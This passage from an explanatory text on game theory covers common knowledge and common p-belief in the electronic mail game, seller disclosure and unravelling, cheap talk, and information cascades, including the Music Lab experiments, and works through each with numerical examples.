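| Ben has received nothing | Conditions are bad (0.94), or Ann's message failed (0.06) | −18.1 | at least 9.4 |
| Ann has sent one message and heard nothing | Her message failed (0.53), or Ben's reply failed (0.47) | −5.8 | 0 |
| Ben has received one message and no answer to his reply | His reply failed (0.53), or Ann's answer failed (0.47) | −5.8 | 0 |
| Ann has received one reply and no answer to her second message | Her second message failed (0.53), or Ben's answer failed (0.47) | −5.8 | 0 |

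In the second row, Ann's message had a 0.1 chance of failing. The chance that it arrived and Ben's reply failed was 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Ann has heard nothing, so the probability that her message failed is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If it failed, Ben has received nothing and plays safe, so she would lose 20 by taking the risk. Even if Ben took the risk when her message arrived, her expected payoff from taking it would be 0.47 × 10 − 0.53 × 20, or about −5.8, so she plays safe. Ben can work this out, so he plays safe in the third row for the same reason, and the same reasoning applies to every later row.

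After seventeen confirmations, both players know that conditions are good, each knows that the other knows, and so on for many levels, but they still play safe. Rubinstein proved that this is the only equilibrium in which Ann plays safe in bad conditions. (In an equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing only their own choices.) A more reliable network doesn't help. Even if only one message in a thousand fails, a player waiting for an answer still thinks it slightly more likely than not that her own last message failed, and the risky action is still worth about −5.

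The problem arises because the players wait for replies. Rubinstein noted that they can coordinate if they expect the exchange to stop after a fixed number of messages. Suppose the computers send only Ann's first message and both players know this. Ann doesn't expect a reply, so not getting one leaves the chance that her message failed at 0.1. If Ben takes the risk whenever he receives the message, Ann's expected payoff from the risky action is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The players therefore do better with one message than with an unlimited number of confirmations.

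### Common p-belief

In the same year, the economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet published a way to measure this difference. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does, and so on without end. As with common knowledge, a single test replaces the list. The fact is common *p*-belief if an event has happened and, whenever that event happens, everyone assigns a probability of at least *p* both to the event and to the fact.

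With a single message, "the message arrived" is such an event. When it happens, Ben is certain of it and Ann assigns it a probability of 0.9, so it is common 0.9-belief that conditions are good. With unlimited confirmations, *p* never rises above 0.47, even though further confirmations add levels of knowledge. The event cannot include cases in which Ben has received nothing, because he would then think that conditions were probably bad, so it must start at some later message. In the earliest case it includes, one player is waiting for an answer and thinks it more likely that the exchange stopped one message sooner, outside the event.

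How high *p* has to be depends on the payoffs. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 20, the risk is worth taking if the probability that the other player will take it is at least 20/(20 + 10), or two-thirds. Common 0.9-belief is therefore enough for coordination, but common 0.47-belief isn't. If the loss from taking the risk alone were 190, the threshold would be 0.95 and the single message would no longer be enough. As the loss grows without limit, the threshold approaches the certainty that the generals demanded.

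Monderer and Samet also extended Aumann's theorem. If agents have a common prior and their posteriors for an event *A* are common *p*-belief, then any two of those posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.9, they differ by at most 0.2.

The proof resembles Aumann's. Let *M* be the event that passes the test, and let *q* be the probability of *A* given *M*. Ann has the same posterior in all of her cells that overlap *M*, and *M* makes up at least a share *p* of each cell's probability. Taking these cells together, her posterior is a weighted average of *q*, with a weight of at least *p*, and some other probability, so it is within 1 − *p* of *q*. The same is true of Ben's, so the two are at most 2(1 − *p*) apart. The economist Zvika Neeman showed in 1996 that the gap is at most 1 − *p*, because the same weights confine both posteriors to the range from *pq* to *pq* + 1 − *p*.

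### Do people need common knowledge at all?

Real generals would surely attack long before the seventeenth message. In *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman imagines generals who held back explaining to their king that seventeen messages weren't enough. He argues that each general only needs to believe that the other will attack. If an angel separately and truthfully told each general that the other would attack, both should attack, even though neither would know what the other had heard.

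Lederman thinks the impossibility results come from idealised models. The usual model assumes that a general attacks only if he believes the other will. Like the hidden assumptions he found in Aumann's theorem, this one holds in every state of the model, which makes it common belief. It follows that generals who attack together must commonly believe that they will. Lederman constructs models in which the generals believe the assumption through any finite number of levels but not through all of them, and can attack together without common belief. He compares the standard result to a theorem of classical physics that treats objects as points, since nobody takes such a theorem as evidence that real objects have no size.

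The electronic mail game is harder for him to explain away, because the risky action isn't part of its equilibrium. He answers that Ann may reasonably doubt that Ben will follow the chain of reasoning to its end. Suppose she has received a reply and thinks that four out of five people in Ben's position would take the risk. Taking it is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 to her on average, so it is rational given what she believes about people.

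He argues that such a belief is reasonable because the game is so unlike ordinary communication. If two friends fail to meet, they share the loss, which is usually smaller than the benefit of meeting. They also choose whether to reply, and reading messages takes effort. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson showed in 2001 that when sending messages is voluntary and paying attention to them takes effort, players can settle into a stable habit of taking the risk after finitely many messages, while ignoring all messages is not stable. People may bring this habit to Rubinstein's game. In experiments that Lederman cites, they do coordinate in that game, though less often than when information is public. But his explanation depends on figures like the four in five, which have to come from observing how people behave.

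His most direct argument against common knowledge uses a game show in which two contestants can see a sapling and each other's faces but cannot talk. If both press a button and the sapling is more than six inches tall, they win a million dollars. Anyone who presses alone, or when the sapling is shorter, pays $10,000. The sapling is 70 inches tall, so obviously they should both press.

Suppose each contestant can judge the height to within six inches and the other's estimate to within one inch. If you correctly estimate 70 inches, you know the sapling is between 64 and 76 inches tall. Your partner's estimate may be 69 or 71, so you know only that he knows the height is between 63 and 77. At the next level, the range is 62 to 78. The bottom of the range drops by an inch at each level and reaches six inches at the 59th. Therefore, although the sapling is in plain view, it is not common knowledge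 that it is more than six inches tall.

A defender of common knowledge could avoid this conclusion only by saying that the chain stops at some height. But then people would have to be able to judge perfectly whether a sapling was just above that height, which Lederman calls absurd. The contestants still have 58 levels of knowledge, which should be more than enough. Lederman does not object to finite levels, and he accepts that public ceremonies may work by giving people more of them, but he denies that anyone needs the whole infinite list.

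### Common knowledge without a common moment

Yoram Moses, who had discovered the problem of simultaneity with Halpern, worked with Yannai Gonczarowski on a definition that keeps the endless list but doesn't require everyone to have the knowledge at the same time. It considers what each agent knows at an event the agent notices, such as sending or receiving a message. Suppose Ann sends Ben a message. Its content is common knowledge between them in this sense if Ann knows, when she sends it, that Ben will know the content when he receives it, that he will then know that she knew it when she sent it, and so on.

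Gonczarowski and Moses prove that sending a message makes its content common knowledge, in their sense, if and only if sending and receipt co-occur, which means that in every possible history either both happen, perhaps at different times, or neither does. Their example is a carrier pigeon that takes seven to eight hours but always arrives. The sender and the receiver do not have common knowledge of the note's content at any moment, but each can act on the note as if they did.

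They also recover Aumann's agreement theorem. Suppose it is common knowledge in the new sense that Ann has one posterior for a fact when she sends a message and Ben has another when he receives it. The same set of histories in which this holds is a union of Ann's cells at the moment of sending and a union of Ben's at the moment of receiving, so Aumann's averaging argument shows that the posteriors are equal. The fact must not change over time. If Ann writes on a rainy Monday and Ben reads her message on a sunny Tuesday, they can disagree about "it is raining today" without either being wrong. For facts that don't change, the theorem covers conversations like those of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis even when the messages arrive with uncertain delays.

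Under the new definition, the generals still lack common knowledge if the enemy can catch their messengers, because Ben may never receive a message that Ann sends. The players in the electronic mail game lack it too. Gonczarowski and Moses consider this the right result, because common knowledge would let the players coordinate, and they can't. When messages may fail to arrive, the agents have to work with probabilities and common *p*-belief.

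### When the messages arrive but the strategy is unknown

Even when messages are instant and perfectly reliable, an agent's choice may not become common knowledge. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, study two agents who must settle on a single value, 0 or 1. One starts with 0 and the other with 1, and they exchange these values reliably, which makes them common knowledge. One of the agents, Ann, then chooses the smaller value without announcing her choice. Her choice of 0 is common knowledge if and only if her strategy, "take the smaller", is common knowledge.

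If Ben doesn't know Ann's strategy, he can't rule out that she chose 1. If he knows it but Ann doesn't know that he does, she can't rule out that he is unsure what she chose. Each level missing from their knowledge of her strategy is therefore also missing from their knowledge of her choice.

A move in the card game Hanabi shows how strategies can matter at lower levels of knowledge. The players cooperate to play cards in ascending order, and they can see everyone's cards except their own. Ann sees that Ben has a 1 and Carol has a 2. In a simplified version of the game, Ann's strategy is to tell Ben if he has no 1, and otherwise to tell Carol about her 2. When Ann gives Carol the hint, Ben can work out that he has a 1 only if he knows Ann's strategy. Ann can count on him to do so only if she knows that he knows it, but the move needs no further levels of knowledge.

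The consensus result requires the whole list because Sierra Miranda and Studer define agreeing on a value as having common knowledge of it. Two programs that only need to produce the same output could do so with less. For example, each could have the rule "take the smaller" built in but have no information about the other's rule.

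## From 1981: when silence gives information away and when it hides it

In the results so far, agents tell the truth and speak whenever the protocol requires it. But a seller who knows her product is poor would rather say nothing. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom asked what buyers can learn from such a seller if she may stay silent but cannot lie. They found that, under certain conditions, buyers can infer from her silence exactly how bad the product is.

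### Why good sellers give bad ones away

Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely. The seller has a test certificate that proves the quality, and showing it costs nothing. Buyers know she has it, and they pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

If sellers of every quality stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 3. A seller with quality 5 could get 5 by showing her certificate, so she shows it. Buyers then know that a silent seller's quality is at most 4, so they offer silent sellers less, which gives the seller with quality 4 a reason to disclose too.

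| Qualities still silent | What buyers pay for silence | What the best silent seller gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Economists call this unravelling. It doesn't have to happen over time, because buyers and sellers can work through the table in their heads. Whenever sellers of two or more qualities stay silent, buyers pay them all the same average price, and those with the best quality would get more by disclosing it. So sellers of at most one quality can stay silent. It has to be the lowest quality, because sellers of anything lower would otherwise stay silent too and collect the higher price.

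A seller might also say something true but vague. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller who says that a box with room for 100 apples contains at least six. If it contained seven, he could have charged more by saying "at least seven", so buyers conclude that it contains exactly six. Because they assume the worst quality that fits his statement, he might as well tell them everything. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes buyers who likewise assume that whatever a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

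Grossman wanted to know whether a law that forces sellers to disclose would add anything to a law against lying. He chose to model a monopolist who will never see his customers again, since such a seller has the most to gain by misleading them, and found that in his model the disclosure law adds nothing. He also considered qualities that are too expensive to check, such as how well a car is built. For these, the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns, and buyers become suspicious of anyone who offers less than full cover.

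### What disclosure costs, and who is listening

Unravelling happens only if disclosure is free, buyers can verify what is disclosed, and it is common knowledge that the seller is informed. The seller must also want buyers to think as highly of the product as possible, and buyers must draw the right conclusion from silence.

A small disclosure cost doesn't always prevent unravelling. If showing the certificate costs 0.4, a seller with quality 2 who discloses keeps 1.6, more than the 1.5 she would get by staying silent with the sellers of quality 1. At a cost of 0.6, the outcome depends on what buyers expect. If they expect only sellers of quality 1 to stay silent, she would get 1 by staying silent, so she discloses and keeps 1.4. If they expect her to stay silent too, she would get 1.5 by doing so, and she stays silent. Full unravelling becomes impossible only when the cost exceeds 1, because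 a seller with quality 2 would then rather let buyers believe the worst. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) gives a general condition of this kind, which is that unravelling fails only if disclosure would leave some sellers worse off than the worst possible belief about them would.

When quality varies continuously, some sellers are only just better than the worst, and any fixed cost of disclosure keeps them silent. A seller at the threshold *T* must get the same from disclosing as from staying silent, a condition that Smith sets out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* and that goes back to work by Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983). If quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and disclosure costs 0.1, then *T* − 0.1 = *T*/2, so sellers below 0.2 stay silent and receive 0.1.

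*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) applies this reasoning to a sender whose secret is the age of an observation. The observation was exact when the sender made it, but the world has changed since. As the observation gets older, further aging changes its value less and less, so the difference eventually falls below any cost of certifying it. Senders therefore certify fresh observations and keep quiet about stale ones.

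Smith points out that sellers would be better off if they could all commit to never disclosing. Buyers pay the correct price on average whatever the sellers reveal, so the sellers as a group spend money on certificates and get nothing back. Each one discloses only to avoid being taken for a worse seller.

Sometimes a sender doesn't want to look as good as possible. Strong sales figures may raise a company's share price but also show potential rivals that the market is worth entering. In some of the models Smith describes, companies withhold such news, and in one, by Alfred Wagenhofer (1990), they disclose only when the news is moderate. A buyer facing a monopolist has even less reason to disclose what she knows, because if she proves exactly what the product is worth to her, he can charge her that amount. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a broad class of games that includes this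 one, and finds equilibria with full, partial and no disclosure.

### When the seller may have nothing to show

Company managers often keep quiet about earnings forecasts, even when publishing them would move the share price without affecting what the company earns. Dye (1985) tried to explain this in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* with a model in which investors can't be sure that the manager has a forecast. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives an example where buyers have the same doubt about a seller, because her product tests are sometimes inconclusive. If she knows that her product is bad, she says nothing, and buyers can't tell her from a seller whose tests were inconclusive.

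Suppose quality is uniform between 0 and 1, and the seller has a one-half chance of having evidence of it. A seller without evidence has no way to prove that she has none. Let *T* be the quality at which an informed seller is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Two groups are then silent:

- sellers without evidence, who are 1/2 of all sellers and have an average quality of 1/2
- informed sellers below *T*, who are *T*/2 of all sellers and have an average quality of *T*/2

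Buyers pay the average quality of the two groups together:

(1/2 × 1/2 + *T*/2 × *T*/2) / (1/2 + *T*/2) = (1 + *T*²) / (2 + 2*T*)

An informed seller at the threshold gets *T* by disclosing, so this price must equal *T*. That gives *T*² + 2*T* − 1 = 0, so *T* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

Sellers with evidence that their quality is below 0.41 therefore say nothing and are paid as if it were 0.41. Sellers without evidence bear the cost, since they also get 0.41 for products worth 0.5 on average. The unravelling stops because these sellers can't leave the silent group, and their presence keeps up the price paid to silent sellers however many informed sellers disclose.

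With a probability *p* that the seller has no evidence, the same calculation gives *T* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*).

| Chance that the seller has no evidence | Informed sellers stay silent below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (unravelling) |
| 1% | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.49 |

Even a one per cent chance that a seller has no evidence lets the worst 9 per cent of informed sellers hide by staying silent. The quality threshold below which informed sellers stay silent is always lower than the average quality of 0.5, because the silent group always includes some who are hiding low quality.

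Unravelling can fail even when a buyer knows the seller has evidence, if the seller doesn't know that he knows. Suppose a buyer has found this out in secret, and a seller with quality 0.3 thinks he is still unsure. She stays silent and expects an offer of 0.41. The buyer infers that her quality is below 0.41 and offers the average of that range, about 0.21. She would have shown him her evidence if she had known what he knew.

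Information can also stay hidden when listeners don't know how much evidence someone has. Suppose an agent wants others to think that the coin of unknown bias in Aumann's example favours heads. He has seen three heads and two tails, and he reports only the heads. A listener who thinks he saw only three tosses puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 4/5, but she would put it at 4/7 if she knew all five results. If she knows that he saw five tosses, she can work out that the two he left out were tails. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) examines this kind of selection among successive generations of agents, whose behaviour determines which signals later agents can choose from. Since 2025, researchers have also studied what AI agents withhold when they trade and negotiate.

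Smith thinks Dye's explanation suits drug companies, because outsiders don't know when the results of a trial will arrive. It doesn't suit managers who, on a call with investors, refuse to give amounts or locations they obviously know. The cost of informing competitors explains their silence better. According to a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that Smith cites, neither model accounts for how often managers volunteer bad news. Both models assume that managers care only about today's share price, but real managers may also fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour.

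### When nobody can check the message

*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) defines a game of verifiable information as one in which each type of sender has a signal that only that type can send, such as a certificate. If the five sellers had no certificates and could only talk, each would claim quality 5, and buyers would learn nothing. The sellers' interests are directly opposed to the buyers' with or without certificates, so the difference between complete disclosure and none comes only from the ability to prove quality.

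Unverifiable talk, which economists call cheap talk, can still be informative if the sender's and receiver's interests partly coincide. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the sender then in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

Suppose an adviser knows the right budget for a project, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 million. The company wants to spend that amount, and the adviser wants it to spend 0.1 million more. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and the amount they want. If the company believed exact figures, the adviser would add 0.1 million to each of them. But he can credibly say "low" when the right budget is below 0.3 million and "high" when it is above.

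The company spends 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. When the right budget is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. When the right budget is lower than 0.3, his only way to exaggerate is to say "high", which would make the company spend too much even for him. He therefore prefers to say "low", and the company can believe him.

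| How much more the adviser wants spent | Most messages he can credibly use | Where one message gives way to the next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | six boundaries |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none, so he conveys nothing |

Agents who round their probabilities to the nearest per cent also send coarse messages, but they could agree to use more decimal places. The adviser and the company can't, because the company would have no reason to believe the extra digits. The adviser may even convey less than the table allows. If the company ignores everything he says, he has no reason to say anything meaningful, and the company is then right to ignore him. Sobel calls this a babbling equilibrium.

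Kono and Kandori (2021), in a corrigendum to the paper, found incorrect statements in the proof that equilibria with intervals exist, and supplied a correct proof of the theorem, which still holds. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested the prediction about diverging interests in the laboratory. They found that senders did convey less as their interests moved away from the receivers', but that their messages were consistently more informative than the theory predicts.

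### Whether people see through silence

When evidence is verifiable, people reveal less than the theory predicts. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling with a game much like the example of the five sellers. The sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to the receiver or says nothing. The receiver then guesses it. The sender earns more for a higher guess, and the receiver earns more for a closer one. Showing the number is free, the sender can't fake it, and both players know that the sender has seen it, so the theory predicts that senders will show every number above 1.

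Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Judging by both their guesses and their reported beliefs, many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender withheld a number. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average those expectations were accurate.

Given such receivers, the senders' silence makes sense. Suppose that senders with a 1 or a 2 say nothing, so that the average hidden number is 1.5, but receivers guess 2. A sender with a 2 then gains nothing by showing it, and a sender with a 1 gets a guess one point above her number by hiding it. The unravelling stops one row before the end of the table, even though everyone knows that the sender is informed. It continues only if receivers reason through to the last row and senders expect them to.

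The excess trust appeared when receivers did not get repeated feedback, which suggests people can learn to interpret silence if they keep finding out what was withheld. Outside the laboratory, they often don't find out. A buyer who decides against a product with no certificate won't see its test result, and one who pays a little too much for it may never see it either.

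## From 1992: how people who copy each other settle on an error

Evidence can go unused even when nobody is hiding it, because people often see what others chose without seeing why. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagined a hundred people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all start out believing that A has a 51 per cent chance of being the better one. Each also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first.

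The first person goes to A. The second can tell that her tip favoured A. Her tip cancels his own tip for B, which leaves only the slight initial preference for A, so he goes there too. The third person learns nothing from his choice, because he would have gone to A whatever his tip was. She is therefore in the same position as he was, and she and everyone after her make the same choice. All hundred eat at A, although their pooled information overwhelmingly favours B.

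This is an information cascade, a run of choices in which each agent copies earlier choices regardless of its own evidence, so the choices stop revealing evidence. Banerjee called it herding, a broader term for choosing something because others chose it. Each person in his example picks the restaurant that is more likely to be better, given what that person knows. None of them is foolish or wants to conform.

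### Why the third agent ignores her own evidence

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) calculated how often agents who copy each other settle on the wrong choice. Suppose a new seed is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Ann, Bob, Carol and a long line of other farmers decide one after another whether to plant it. Each has run a small private trial that gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. They can see what earlier farmers planted but not the results of their trials, and a farmer who finds the two choices equally good tosses a coin.

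Ann follows the result of her trial, so Bob can tell from her field what it was. If his own result matches hers, he makes the same choice. If it doesn't, the two results cancel out and he tosses the coin.

| Private trials | Both choose rightly | They choose differently | Both choose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.49 | – | – |
| Ann's right, Bob's wrong | 0.105 | 0.105 | – |
| Ann's wrong, Bob's right | – | 0.105 | 0.105 |
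| Both wrong | – | – | 0.09 |
| Total | 0.595 | 0.21 | 0.195 |

Both plant the new seed with probability 0.595 if it is better and 0.195 if it is worse. So if both have planted it, the chance that it is better is 0.595/0.79, or about 0.75, before Carol considers her own trial. A favourable trial would raise this to 0.88, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 0.57. Carol plants the new seed either way, because both figures are above one-half.

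Ann's choice reveals the result of her trial and Bob's reveals something about his, but Carol's choice reveals nothing about hers. Dan and everyone after him are in the same position as Carol, so even the thousandth farmer to plant the seed adds no evidence for it.

If Ann and Bob choose differently, their trials must have disagreed. Carol then follows her own trial, as Ann did, and Dan is in Bob's position. Eve, the fifth farmer, is the next who might ignore her evidence. The chance that no cascade has started falls to about 4 per cent after four farmers (0.21 × 0.21) and 0.04 per cent after ten. About 25 per cent of the cascades that start are wrong (0.195/0.79), so about 25 per cent of all sequences end with everyone making the wrong choice.

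Copying helps the individual farmer a little. Carol is right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if she relied only on her trial. But the group wastes nearly all of its evidence. The last column of this table shows how often three farmers would be wrong if they shared their results and went with the majority.

| How often a private trial is right | Long lines that end in a wrong cascade | Groups of three that would be wrong after comparing results |
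|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37% | 35% |
| 70% | 25% | 22% |
| 80% | 14% | 10% |
| 90% | 6% | 3% |

Three farmers who talk are therefore more reliable than an endless line of farmers who only look at each other's fields. If each farmer in the line could see the results of all earlier trials, later farmers would almost certainly choose correctly.

### Why the agreement theorem does not prevent this

The farmers share a common prior, reason perfectly and all see every choice. But a farmer can only plant the seed or not, whereas the agents in Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's conversations reached agreement by announcing their exact posteriors.

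So when Carol plants, the others can't tell whether she puts the chance that the new seed is better at 0.57 or at 0.88. Her posterior never becomes common knowledge, so Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to it. If she announced 0.57, everyone would know that her trial had gone badly. If Dan's trial had also gone badly, he would then put the chance at 0.36 and stay with the old seed.

The probability of 0.75 that follows from Ann's and Bob's choices alone does become common knowledge. It is also well calibrated, since about three-quarters of cascades are right. The farmers in a wrong cascade have reasoned correctly from the little evidence that reached them.

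Wrong cascades therefore depend on how much an action can reveal about an agent's beliefs. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 result by the economist In Ho Lee that behaviour generally converges on the right action when agents can choose from a continuous range. If a farmer planted more of her land the more confident she was, others could infer her posterior from how much she planted. Banerjee's formal model also has a continuous range of options, but only the exactly right option gives any reward, so agents gain nothing by moving slightly towards what their own evidence suggests.

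It also matters that each farmer decides only once. Ann never hears about Carol's trial and couldn't change her mind if she did. Other models let agents exchange opinions repeatedly.

### What can break a cascade

A cascade rests on the evidence of the first few agents, however many have joined it since. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public signal weaker than any single agent's private evidence can therefore break it. Suppose a research station publishes an unfavourable result from a test of the seed that is right only 60 per cent of the time. A farmer whose own trial was also unfavourable now gives the seed a 0.47 chance of being better, instead of 0.57, and doesn't plant it. A farmer whose trial was favourable still plants it. Farmers' choices therefore reveal their private evidence again, no matter how many had planted the seed before the test.

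One such test may only start another cascade, but repeated tests make the right outcome much more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated this effect for a line of a thousand agents whose private signals are right 75 per cent of the time, with each test giving a public signal as reliable as a private one.

| Average number of public signals per thousand agents | Chance that the thousandth agent is in the right cascade |
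|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.98 |

The effect of public information also depends on when it is released. Once a cascade has begun, choices no longer reveal anything, so public information can only help. But before the first choice, a vague announcement can leave some agents worse off, because it may influence the early choices so much that they reveal less. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest this is a reason not to publicise sketchy findings about the benefits of foods such as oat bran.

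A better informed newcomer can also break a cascade. If Fay's trials are right 80 per cent of the time, an unfavourable result outweighs everything she can learn from the other farmers' fields, and she doesn't plant. If the farmers who come after her know how accurate her trials are, they start using their own evidence again.

The same expertise does harm when the expert decides first. If Ann's trials were right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's 70 per cent, Bob and all the others would always copy her, so the whole line would be right 71 per cent of the time. If hers were right only 69 per cent of the time, Bob would follow his own trial, and the line would eventually settle on the right choice in about 80 per cent of cases. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that a group might do best to let its least informed members decide first, though they find it hard to see how such an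 order would arise by itself.

The third way out depends on how strong private evidence can be. In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (2000), the economists Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen distinguished bounded signals, whose strength has a limit, from unbounded ones. If signals are unbounded, there is always some chance that the next agent's evidence will outweigh the earlier choices, however strongly they favour one option. Smith and Sørensen proved that agents who all want the same thing then settle on the right choice with probability 1, but with bounded signals they may settle on the wrong one.

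With unbounded signals, every choice conveys some information. Suppose one farmer in a hundred has a trial that is never wrong. If the others are all planting a bad seed, the first farmer with such a trial refuses to plant it. Everyone knows that only someone with proof would refuse, so the cascade ends. Until then, each additional farmer who plants makes the seed look slightly better, because she evidently had no proof against it. The chance that a wrong cascade survives the next 100 farmers is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, and for 500 farmers it is less than 1 per cent. So correction is certain eventually, but it can be slow. Smith and Sørensen also found that when people want different things, learning can stop even though they still make different choices, because nobody can tell whether a choice reflects evidence or taste.

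### Cascades in the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to know whether people are in a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention interviews in which Iowa farmers reported waiting nine years on average between hearing of hybrid corn and planting it. They think new evidence of its benefits probably ended a cascade of refusals. But nobody recorded what private evidence the farmers had, so the farmers may just have been waiting for proof. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites a more serious case from a 2010 study by Juanjuan Zhang, in which patients turned down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

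Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, solved the problem by supplying the private evidence themselves. The *a* urn contained two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the *b* urn contained one *a* and two *b*s. The experimenters secretly chose one urn at random. Six people then took turns to look privately at one ball from it and announce which urn they thought it was. The experimenters put the ball back each time and paid people for correct answers. Each ball had a two in three chance of matching the urn's label, so if the first two people both announced the *a* urn, a third who saw a *b* should normally have announced the *a* urn too.

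In the main version of the experiment, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier announcements were one-sided enough to start one. Some were wrong because the first people happened to draw misleading balls. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and also observed substantial cascades when they rewarded people for conforming. Professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade behaved similarly in a 2007 experiment by Alevy, Haigh and List, sometimes following others into errors they would have avoided by relying on their own signals.

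Later work found that people nevertheless copy less than they should. Georg Weizsäcker's *Do we follow others when we should?* (2010) combined 13 such experiments and examined cases where people would have done best to follow others against their own signal. In these cases they earned only 53 per cent of the possible payoff, hardly more than by choosing at random, because they gave their own signals too much weight.

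This mistake hurts the person who makes it but helps everyone who comes later. If Carol sees two fields of the new seed and still follows her own unfavourable trial, she lowers her chance of being right from 57 to 43 per cent. But anyone who knows that she decides this way can tell from her choice how her trial came out. In longer experiments by Jacob Goeree and colleagues (2007), with 20 or 40 people in a line, cascades tended to break for this reason. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed their data and found that when about 90 per cent of earlier people had chosen the wrong urn, 77 per cent of the next ones did, and when 64 per cent had, 57 per cent did.

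Van de Rijt argues that this comparison shows whether an error will last. A group locks in on the worse option only if people choose it at least as often as those before them did. Suppose that 15 per cent of people would choose it on their own, but 95 per cent of the first group happen to. If influence moves the next group halfway from 15 to 95 per cent, 55 per cent of its members choose the worse option. If the two groups are the same size, the option's overall share falls to 75 per cent. The third group sees that share, and 45 per cent of its members choose the worse option, so the error fades even though people are strongly influenced at every step.

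### The Music Lab

In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested social influence on a much larger scale, with more than 14,000 people and a matter of taste. Salganik describes the puzzle behind the project in *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets*: hit songs are vastly more successful than average ones, yet nobody seems able to predict which ones will be hits. If the hits were simply much better, experts ought to be able to pick them out.

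The researchers built a website, the Music Lab, where visitors could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. Visitors in the independent condition saw nothing about what others had done. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so differences between them had to come from chance and from people's influence on each other. Salganik and Watts (2009) used this multiple-worlds design to isolate the effect of social influence, and other researchers have since run it with AI agents.

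Popular songs were more dominant in the influence worlds than in the independent condition, and each world had different hits. The best songs in the independent condition rarely did badly in the influence worlds and the worst rarely did well, but the results for songs in between varied widely. One song that ranked 26th of the 48 in the independent condition came first in one world and 40th in another. The effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid.

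Van de Rijt asked whether these differences were permanent. He measured each song's appeal by its downloads in the independent condition. He then split the downloads in each influence world into an earlier and a later half, and compared the ranking in each half with the ranking by appeal. The later half matched the ranking by appeal more closely than the earlier half in 15 of the 16 worlds.

| | Average correlation with appeal, first half | Average correlation with appeal, second half | What visitors without social information would have produced in the second half |
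|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (grid) | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Experiment 2 (ranked list) | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

In the first experiment, the later visitors' choices matched appeal almost as well as if they had seen no download counts. Van de Rijt considers the correction nearly complete in both experiments, but in the second a clear gap remained, and in one of its worlds the match got slightly worse. The lead of worse songs over better ones tended to disappear. A slightly better song can still become far more popular than it would have without the counts, so his result doesn't contradict the original finding about how unequal success was.

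In a harder follow-up test in 2008, Salganik and Watts secretly reversed the download counts in two worlds partway through, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular and vice versa. In the 20 pairs of songs where this put the worse song ahead, the better one always gained ground. The best song had the worst one's count and appeared at the bottom of the page, but later visitors still downloaded it more often than the worst song, by 99 to 58 in one world and 75 to 74 in the other.

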